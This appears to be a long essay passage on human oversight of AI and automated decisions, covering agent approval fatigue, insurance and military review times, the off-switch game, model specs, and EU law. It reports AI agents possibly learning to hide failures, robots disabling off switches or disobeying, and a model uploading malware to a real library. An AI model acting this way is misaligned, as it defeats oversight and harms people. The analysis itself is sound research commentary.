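Suppose an AI agent takes 600 actions an hour and a careful check of each one takes 30 seconds. One reviewer can check 120 actions an hour, or 20% of them, and that share falls as more agents are added.

| Agents | Actions an hour | Share one reviewer can check carefully | Time per action if she checks them all | Reviewers needed to check all of them carefully |
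|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 20% | 6 seconds | 5 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 4% | 1.2 seconds | 25 |
| 20 | 12,000 | 1% | 0.3 seconds | 100 |

If a single agent waited for the reviewer to check every action, an hour of its work would take about five hours longer.

The reviewer could instead check 120 of one agent's 600 hourly actions at random. If 6 of the 600 would do harm, she would see about one of them. If she found nothing wrong, she could be about 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of the agent's actions were harmful, but that could still mean almost 15 harmful actions an hour. Sampling can therefore help someone over the loop decide whether to change the agent's rules, but it won't let someone in the loop stop every harmful action.

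Many actions need no check, which leaves people with less to review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions taken inside OpenAI by Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex stayed within limits set beforehand in 9,280 of them. Under manual approval, the other 720 would have interrupted a person, which would still take six hours at 30 seconds each.

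### Approving what an agent does

The best evidence on how people handle these interruptions comes from programmers, whose coding agents often ask permission before running a command. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent accepted 93% of these requests, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Anthropic blames "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But most of the commands were probably safe, so a careful user would have approved most of them too.

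To test how carefully people review permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to support making the automated check its default. The testers also worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects. Even so, fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since more than four in five missed the command early in a session, when they had seen few requests.

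Some approval requests are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. Of the 290 reports in that study, 105 involved a problem with user review. In 80 of them the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the request contained too little information for an informed decision. Some of the users who switched off the requests would otherwise have faced hundreds in a session.

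The programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that the automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone too far, Anthropic found that its check missed 17%. The company said the check was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

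People seem to take more care when an agent shows them a whole plan. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. This is encouraging for the division of labour, because a user can compare a plan with what she wants, even if she can't tell what a particular command will do.

However, reviewing the plan or the finished work doesn't protect people from everything an agent does in between. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. An agent could delete a customer database while writing excellent code, and the code would show no trace of it. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems were more likely to approve actions this way, so knowing the danger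 apparently wasn't enough to make them check closely.

Experience also changes how people supervise. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's usage data, reports that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its steps, compared with 5% for new users. They relied less on approving actions beforehand and more on stepping in as the agent worked. That may be a sensible use of their attention, as long as they interrupt before the agent does damage.

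### How oversight wears down the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to pursue her own goal while approving the agent's steps and working out what might go wrong. The agent produces text faster than she can read it, so she starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming it will follow its plan. She also does less of the work herself and gradually loses the knowledge she needs to judge the agent's work.

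Mitchell and colleagues think training could make this worse. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that an agent has done well. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, the next version may produce more of them, even if nobody intends it, and its users will find it even easier to approve without thinking. An agent might also learn which failures people rarely notice and become better at hiding them.

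Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine gives people a page to evaluate, while an agent prompts them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt while agents improve so quickly.

Anthropic's test supports the claim that attention fades during a session, but it can't show whether people lose skill over several years of supervising agents. On skill loss, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on evidence from other uses of automation, studies of people using chatbots, and overseers' self-reports. They describe the training loop as a possibility.

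The proposed remedies include giving reviewers regular breaks, rotating them between tasks and sometimes having them do the work without AI. Employers could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. These measures seem sensible, but most would reduce how much reviewers get done, which employers may be reluctant to accept.

### Insurance claims in seconds

The health insurer Cigna used a much simpler machine, called PxDx. It compared the code for each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000. A former Cigna doctor said signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

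The 300,000 denials take 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each, which is full-time work for roughly 75 doctors over the two months. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the system's development, told ProPublica that manual review would require hiring many more doctors.

One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, a physician, appealed to Cigna and lost. He then took the case to an outside reviewer, who found the test had been justified. By then, seven months had passed since the test. In one document, Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

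Cigna replied that the process was simple code matching and involved no AI. It said the process covered about 50 low-cost procedures, applied only after patients were treated, and automatically paid 94% of the claims it reviewed. The company said its medical directors did review claims where the codes didn't match, and that doctors could resubmit a claim with a corrected code. It also said that savings went to its clients, not to its own profits. Cigna called the news story inaccurate but didn't give its own figure for how long reviews took.

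The software may not have replaced careful review. Muney said that for cheap claims, Cigna had found it less expensive to pay than to investigate. For example, it paid every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the patient's file until it considered adding the test to the PxDx list. It estimated that the addition would cause more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. After the change, a lack of time for review meant that some patients were no longer paid.

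The courts have not settled whether this was lawful. Courthouse News reported that in 2025 a federal judge allowed part of a class action to go ahead, partly because Cigna's terms required a doctor to evaluate the need for care.

People can also be short of time when no machine recommends an answer. Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance and four and a half for deciding about a hospital discharge, according to a ProPublica article republished by PNHP, an American doctors' group. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues telling her they couldn't do the job well in four minutes.

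### Seconds per target

The best-known military account is journalist Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article in +972 Magazine about an Israeli system called Lavender. Anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, and handled dozens a day. The officers said the main check was often whether the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

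The Israeli military denied that it used an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that it met the requirements of international law and military rules. Outsiders can't check either account against the records.

If the officer's account is accurate, the number of targets alone doesn't explain such short checks. Checking fifty targets at 20 seconds each takes about 17 minutes. Unless other work filled his day, he could have spent five minutes on each and finished in just over four hours. Commanders' demand for targets, or a belief that the system was reliable enough, may have mattered more than the system's speed.

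In 2024, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported on the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which uses targeting software from the Pentagon's Project Maven. The corps' goal was to be able to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. About 20 people were doing work that had taken more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. If those 20 met the goal and divided the decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Pentagon policy requires that weapon systems allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no minimum time for each decision.

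### Why review gets cut

Armies want to decide quickly because the enemy may strike first. Companies face similar but milder pressure. Suppose two firms sell software written by AI agents, and each can review the work carefully or cut the review. The table gives one firm's profit, in invented units.

| | Rival reviews carefully | Rival cuts review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm reviews carefully | 10 | 4 |
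| Firm cuts review | 12 | 7 |

The firm earns more by cutting review, whatever its rival does. Even if neither firm thinks cutting review is a good idea, both will do it if they reason this way. Each will then earn 7, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept reviewing.

Software development shows signs of this pressure. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that a team of agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to wait for permission. Anthropic says business customers who use its automated check complete about 25% more code changes, though the teams that adopted it may have been faster anyway. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software workers decide what agents may do, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

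The result changes if firms pay for their mistakes. If a firm that cuts review loses another 4 units in fines or lost customers, its profit falls to 8 when its rival reviews and 3 when the rival doesn't, so careful review becomes the better choice in both cases. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that poorly controlled AI will often make too many errors to be worth using, so businesses will have their own reasons to keep it under control.

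That argument is most convincing when customers notice the mistake and can go elsewhere. A software firm whose agent deletes its customers' data will probably lose those customers. An insurer has less to fear from a wrong denial if it expects only 5% of people to appeal.

### Gradual disempowerment

"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, considers the effect of this pressure on a whole society. It argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI rebelling or any sudden disaster. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can fill those roles more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to give people what they want, even if people can still vote.

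Suppose a neighbouring town lets AI approve building permits in minutes, while the flood town's council takes six weeks to review each one. Builders move to the neighbouring town, and the flood town loses jobs and tax revenue. The council then automates its approvals too, although most residents liked the old process. Residents still elect the councillors, who now make fewer decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues also think that losses in one area would make losses in other areas harder to resist. A company that no longer needed many workers could use its wealth to influence the government, which could then weaken the rules that protected people from the company. They fear that people might eventually lose too much influence to ever regain it, and they consider that outcome an existential catastrophe.

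Critics object that people with loyal AI systems could ask for a warning and act on it. An AI adviser might warn the flood council that it was slowly giving up control of the town. The warning would help if the council hadn't noticed, but it wouldn't bring back the builders. The two towns would have to agree to slow down together, or a higher authority would have to make them. AI might help them negotiate an agreement, but each town would still be tempted to break it.

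Another objection is that slow adoption would give people time to notice what they were losing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through high-risk work, because safety limits how fast organisations can adopt it. Adoption has been much faster in programming. In surveys cited by Wu and colleagues, the share of developers using AI agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026, though the second survey was smaller. Programming is usually less dangerous than running a hospital, so AI may be spreading quickly in programming and slowly in high-risk work.

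It is also hard to say when delegation becomes disempowerment. Someone who hires an accountant gives up many small decisions and may gain more control over her life. The same could be true of a council that stopped reading building permits and spent the time on its flood plan. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible way for people to lose influence, but nobody has measured how much they have lost or shown that the loss must continue.

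### Decisions that can wait

The flood town has no rival that will build a better sea wall if the council takes another month. Suppose the wall would prevent £120 million of damage in a flood that has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected cost of a month's delay is then

1% × £120 million ÷ 12 = £100,000

If a month's debate had a 10% chance of leading the council to a plan worth £5 million more to the town, the debate would be worth £500,000 on average, and waiting would be the better choice. That would still be true if an AI produced its analysis in ten minutes instead of six months, and the council would have more time to argue about what mattered. But if the river were rising tonight, people could die because of the same delay.

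Many important decisions are more like the wall than the evacuation, and institutions often slow them down on purpose. Parliaments debate a bill at several stages, and planning authorities wait for objections before they approve a building. During most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index stops trading on American stock exchanges for 15 minutes. Traders compete over tiny fractions of a second, but the halt applies to all of them, so none loses ground to a rival by waiting.

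Delay can hurt people too, as it did the patient who fought Cigna for months over a blood test. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the time to review the AI's work. For example, councillors could receive the AI's report a month before the vote and not open it until the evening before.

Many small, fast decisions can also settle a large one before people have made it. Suppose the council gives itself a year to choose between the sea wall and relocation, while an AI approves one new house a day on the flood plain. By the end of the year there could be 365 more homes to move, and the council might no longer be able to afford relocation. To keep both options open, the council would have to limit what the AI could approve during that year.

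## When should the machine ask, and when can people set the values in advance?

If the flood council limits what an AI can approve during the year, it has to decide which cases the AI must bring back. Asking is most useful when the AI is unsure what people want, a mistake would do serious harm, and the people it asks are likely to judge well. When nobody has time to answer, people have to set their values beforehand, but their instructions may not fit a case they didn't foresee.

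### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine does better by letting a person stop it. In their game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know whether a human would like the result. The robot moves first and has three choices:

1. It can act at once, without giving the human a say.
2. It can propose the action and wait, so that the human can allow it or switch the robot off.
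3. It can switch itself off.

The robot's goal is to give the human what she wants. If she knows what that is and never makes a mistake, she will allow the action only when it is good for her, and will press the switch to prevent it when it is bad. Waiting for her decision is therefore never worse than acting without it, and it is better whenever the action could be either good or bad for her.

A robot that is certain of its goal has no such reason to wait. It can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable the switch in case a person presses it by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that developers should build machines that are suitably uncertain about what people want.

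The off-switch model also covers people who make mistakes. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool has fairly good information about what it should do, while the toddler has little idea when to stop it, so giving her an off switch would be irresponsible. Letting someone intervene becomes less valuable as the machine's uncertainty falls or the person's errors grow. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any beliefs the machine might have and any pattern of human error.

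### What asking is worth

Suppose an AI could strengthen the riverbank by felling a row of old trees. It thinks there is a 70% chance that this would be good for the residents by their own values, worth 10 points, and a 30% chance that losing the trees would matter more to them, for a result of −20. Leaving the trees alone is worth 0. Then

acting at once = 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

If the AI asks a councillor who always judges correctly, the trees come down only when that is good for the residents, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, then

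asking = 0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20 = 7 − 13e

Asking is better than acting as long as e is below 0.46, so even someone slightly more reliable than a coin toss is worth consulting. After subtracting 3 points for the delay and the councillor's time, asking is better only if e is below 0.23.

If the AI learns more about the residents and can correctly put the chance of a good result at 95%, acting at once is worth 8.5 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10.5e. Even if asking takes no time or effort, it helps only when e is below about 0.10.

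| Chance of a good result | Acting at once | Asking someone who never errs | Asking pays if the error rate is below | The same, if asking costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% | 23% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% | 8% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% | Never pays |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10% | Never pays |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Never pays |

A councillor who is wrong 15% of the time is worth asking when the AI's confidence is 90%, but not when it is 95%, even though her judgment is no worse. As AI improves, people have to be more accurate for their answers to help, so this reason for consulting them gets weaker.

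The downside of asking also depends on which other agents need an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. An agent missing a detail can search for it, perhaps in the person's emails, or ask her. Once it has finished everything it can do without the detail, its best choice depends on how many searches have failed. Giving agents more work that doesn't need the answer can make them ask sooner, presumably because they can keep working while they wait. Asking sooner puts more demand on the person.

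### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that the robot's best policy may be to act without asking, even if the human always reasons well.

In their example, a woman wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code that works properly on only one version, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0.

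| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she can't tell which code she is approving, so she should say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs the version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the other code, the average rises to 1.75. If it could tell her which code it had, she would approve only the two combinations that work, for an average of 2.

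Garber and colleagues show that if either the person or the AI can share everything it has observed, the other can make the decision without any loss. But giving the person somewhat more information, or letting the two communicate a little, can make the AI defer less under the best policy.

The flood council is in a similar position. It knows things about the residents that the AI doesn't, the AI has read far more about the river than the council could, and neither can tell the other everything. If the councillors want the AI to ask them, they should require it to, because its uncertainty about their values won't always give it a reason to ask.

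### A machine that is confident and wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that receives a series of orders from a person who sometimes orders the wrong thing. The robot uses the orders to estimate what she cares about, then does whatever seems best by that estimate, even if that means disobeying her. In the long run, it serves her better than a robot that always obeys.

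That result assumes the robot can represent everything she cares about. When the researchers removed some of those considerations from a simulated robot's model, it disobeyed more often than it should have and could do worse than an obedient robot. Adding irrelevant considerations did much less harm and made the robot more obedient.

Suppose the AI's model leaves out ties between neighbours, and the council orders the AI to protect a street it would have cleared. The AI may treat the order as a mistake, even though the order is evidence that its model is missing something.

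Milli and colleagues suggest a way to catch this. The robot obeys every order during a trial period and checks whether any set of values it can represent would explain each one. If it can't explain many of the orders, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots might eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until then.

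Overconfidence causes a similar problem in the case of the trees. Suppose the AI puts the chance of a good result at 95% when the evidence supports only 70%, and the councillor errs 20% of the time. The AI calculates that asking is worth 7.4 and acting is worth 8.5, so it fells the trees without asking, and the councillor has no chance to correct the mistake. At a 70% chance, asking is worth 4.4 and acting only 1.

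### The right to be asked

In the off-switch game, a person's veto matters only for its effect on the result. But an elected council that errs 20% of the time may still have the right to decide whether to cut down the town's trees. As Estlund argued about experts, knowing better doesn't by itself give anyone authority over others. A toddler in a car has no comparable right to choose the route.

The game also has a single human whose wishes are already settled, whereas nine councillors may want nine different things. If their choice is hard in Chang's sense, there may be no right answer for the AI to discover until they commit to one. The calculation is therefore a better guide to when an assistant should interrupt someone about her own affairs than to when an AI should consult a council about the town's affairs.

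People can instead decide beforehand which actions need approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends considering whether an action is reversible, whether it affects other people, how sure the agent is of the user's intent, what the action costs, and whether the agent has done it before. Irreversible actions always need approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person.

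Under either scheme, the AI would have to ask about the trees however sure it was, because nobody can replace an old tree. This requirement protects people from an overconfident AI, provided the AI doesn't also decide what counts as irreversible. It works less well when harm builds up gradually, as it would with the new houses on the flood plain.

### Weights, thresholds and limits

A rule about when to ask the council doesn't help if the river rises faster than the council can meet. The council can prepare by setting a threshold, such as telling the AI to order an evacuation whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%. By choosing 10%, the council in effect judges a missed flood to be nine times as bad as a false alarm.

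The councillors probably had an ordinary night in mind when they set the threshold at 10%. During a snowstorm, an evacuation could itself kill people. If that makes a false alarm three times as bad as usual, the threshold should rise to 3 ÷ (3 + 9), or 25%. An AI that follows the rule will still evacuate people at 10%. The council could add an exception for snow, but it is unlikely to think of every exception it needs.

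A hard limit forbids an action whatever its benefits. For example, the council might tell the AI never to open the sluice towards the next village. Unlike a weight, this limit holds even if the AI wrongly estimates that opening the sluice would do enormous good. But it also holds when the village is empty and opening the sluice would save forty homes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this difficulty to what economists call incomplete contracts. Nobody can write a goal in advance that produces the right behaviour in every situation, just as no building contract covers everything that might happen on the site.

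### Written principles for AI models

AI companies now publish long documents that set out how their models should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the document combines hard rules, which neither users nor businesses building on the model can override, with a larger set of defaults, which apply unless someone asks for something else. For example, a user can override a default by asking the model to insult her for fun, but she can't override the rule against helping her make a bomb.

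OpenAI says its goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. It wants them to follow a chain of command among OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would dislike the result. It also rejects the idea that a clever enough model could work everything out from an instruction like "be helpful and safe", because intelligence doesn't determine how to trade off one value against another. If that instruction were the only rule, people would have nothing specific to argue about, and the model would make the decisions.

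Anthropic has moved further away from detailed rules. It published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023, but Claude struggled to apply those guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). The January 2026 version relies more on explaining principles but keeps some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons (Azar, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, 2026).

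Principles can cover cases that nobody listed, but the model has to interpret them. A rule such as "never recommend demolishing an occupied home" settles what the flood council's AI should do about one kind of plan. The principle "respect people's attachment to their homes" applies to every plan, but the AI has to judge how much weight to give that attachment relative to safety.

Publishing a principle also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may fall short. OpenAI gives several reasons for such failures, including that training can't cover every situation and that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently when circumstances change.

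Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Mythos 5 model wrongly concluded that it was dealing with a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library to complete a task. The malware stayed up for less than an hour, but uploading it arguably broke one of the constitution's hard constraints. The mistake was at least partly factual. A rule against attacking real computers gives little protection if the AI believes the computers aren't real, so even a hard limit depends on good estimates of the facts.

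Microsoft published its own code of conduct on 14 September 2026, which includes a rule that if a user tries to turn the model off, the model should let them. The rule applies however uncertain the model is and however often the user errs. It therefore avoids the main weakness of the off-switch game, but Microsoft still has to get its models to obey it.

### Voting on values, betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson proposed dividing the labour of government in much the same way, with markets doing the forecasting instead of AI. In *Futarchy*, he describes a system in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and speculators bet on which policies would raise it. His motto is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, Hanson (2013) argues that democracies often fail to bring together what people know, while speculative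 markets are good at it.

In the flood town, the council would choose a measure of how well the town was doing. Traders would bet on what the score would be if the town built the sea wall, and separately on what it would be if the town restored the river. The town would adopt the plan with the higher predicted score, and bets on the other plan would be cancelled. Years later, somebody would measure the result and pay the traders who had bet correctly.

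The choice of measure can determine which option wins. GreaterWrong, a mirror of the discussion site LessWrong, lists possible targets including national income over 4, 8 or 30 years, happiness surveys and a measure of family values. Suppose traders expect the sea wall to raise the town's income by 3% over 4 years and 2% over 30, while they expect river restoration to raise it by 1% over 4 years and 5% over 30. If voters choose the 4-year measure, they have chosen the wall, perhaps without realising it. The economist Tyler Cowen said he would bet against futarchy because he doubted that values and beliefs could be separated so easily.

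Prices can also mislead people about causes. If traders think the council will build the wall only after bad news about the river, they will predict a low score for a town with a wall, even if the wall would help. A small town might also attract too few traders to produce a useful price.

### Targets that drift and values that change

A measure can stop reflecting what people meant by it once someone tries to raise it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose the council measures community by the share of residents who still live in the town after five years. When the council chooses this measure, people who stay mostly do so because they like their neighbours. The AI then finds that the council could raise the share from 80% to 95% by offering repair grants that residents must pay back if they move away. Some residents would then stay only because they couldn't afford to leave.

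The AI has correctly judged the effect of the grants on the measure, so a more accurate forecast wouldn't help. A wider search could make matters worse by finding more ways to raise the score without helping anyone. Futarchy has the same weakness, because traders earn money by predicting the official measure, whether or not it still reflects what voters care about.

People's values can also change after they have written them down. As Dewey pointed out, people revise their aims as they learn what those aims require. After two false alarms, the residents might decide that a night in the sports hall is worse than they had thought and want a higher threshold for evacuation. If the council had fixed the threshold for ten years, the AI would be following wishes the residents no longer had.

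AI companies expect to revise their documents. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour no more than three months ahead of its current models. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) reports that the 18 August update clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises. It also added a section on being clear about what a model can and can't do, and dropped guidance meant for older models. Neerav Kingsland, of Anthropic's internal think tank, told the Harvard audience that by 2036 the company would probably look back horrified at the mistakes in its constitution.

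Frequent revision helps correct such mistakes, but it gives power to whoever makes the revisions. A change to a model's defaults could affect flood plans in towns whose residents have not changed their minds.

### Whose values?

When a council uses a commercial AI, the company that made it also sets some of the values, by writing the hard rules and choosing the defaults. If the council doesn't say how the AI should treat renters, the AI will use whatever default it learned in training.

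Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who reviewed Claude's constitution, said Anthropic had openly acknowledged that the document was not a constitution in the legal sense, because it didn't come from the people it governs. The Harvard Gazette reported that more than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, including a California judge and a Vatican official. Such reviewers may notice problems the company missed, but the company chooses whom to consult and what to do with their advice.

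For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries each review 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot on subjects where people's values differ. They ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, so that OpenAI could compare its written principles with people's preferences.

The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most of the gaps concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories, so the 80% figure is least informative about the questions people argue over most. The ranking model had also learned from human preference data, so some of its agreement with people may come from that data rather than from the Model Spec.

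OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. It adopted some, deferred others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. Its reviewers considered risks that participants had no reason to think about when judging a single answer, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. That is a sensible reason not to treat the rankings as votes, but it also means the company had the final say. OpenAI adds that public input is less likely to change rules higher in the chain of command, which users can't override.

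In OpenAI's consultation, a researcher who read the participants' explanations could infer that people would want a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but an automated analysis of the same explanations missed this. Reading every explanation by hand would be impractical with a million participants, so a larger consultation would have to rely more on AI to identify what people value.

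All the participants could read English, and OpenAI had chosen the requests they saw. They judged each answer separately and didn't have to say how much of one principle they would give up for another. A flood council that consulted its residents this way still wouldn't know what weights to give the AI. OpenAI also didn't check its final proposals with the participants, so it may have misread what they wanted.

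## What makes a human decision point more than a signature?

No matter how carefully the flood council sets its values in advance, somebody still has to accept or refuse what the AI proposes. That person adds more than a signature if she can decide differently, knows enough to tell when she should, and does so when she has good reason. Laws increasingly require the first two. It is harder to ensure by law that reviewers change bad decisions, and every remedy researchers have tried works in some conditions and fails in others.

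### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to give their point of view, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

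The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union partly closed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, she asked SCHUFA about the data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

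The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The EU court ruled that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA, the company that produced the score, would say that it had decided nothing, and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

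In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at real authority instead of formal authority. In *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), issued the same day, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information called the judgment ground-breaking for AI-based decisions.

The court didn't specify how much reliance is too much. If a bank refuses everyone with a low score, its staff may be following the score automatically, or they may have read each file and agreed. Article 22 also covers only decisions about individuals. It could protect a resident if an AI scored households for relocation grants, but it doesn't cover the council's decision on whether to build a sea wall.

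### Uber's reviewers

Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that people had made the decisions to close four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that its software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Its protocols required them to consider facts besides the software's findings.

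In April 2023 the court ruled for three of the drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had asked those three drivers for their side. Fountain Court Chambers, a group of London barristers, reports that the court did not consider the reviews "much more than a purely symbolic act". According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, the court knew of no case in which the risk team had contacted a blocked driver and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account.

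The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible. An interview can give a reviewer information that the software lacks, as callers did for the hotline workers in Allegheny County. But an interview doesn't prove that the reviewer was free to keep the account open.

Under EU guidance, a reviewer must have both the authority and the competence to change the decision (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*). An Amsterdam court held that companies must tell drivers which factors an automated decision took into account and roughly how much each one counted. Metikoš, a legal researcher, objects that the court limited this right to fully automated decisions. If a reviewer makes the final decision but an algorithm plays a crucial part in it, the driver may get no explanation of the algorithm. Even after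 drivers won in court, Uber failed to give two of them the information they were owed, and a court penalised the company, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, published by the drivers' union ADCU.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over a separate complaint from more than 170 drivers. The French regulator CNIL, which first received the complaint, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some of those with low ratings, with no human involved. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Uber is appealing and that the company says people do take part in these decisions today. If so, the question of what those people do arises here too, as it did in the Amsterdam case.

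British law now treats a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement", according to the version in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

### What a reviewer needs

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were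 due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly how to meet these duties or who the overseer should be. She says companies often end up rehiring, as contractors, the senior staff they let go to pay for AI.

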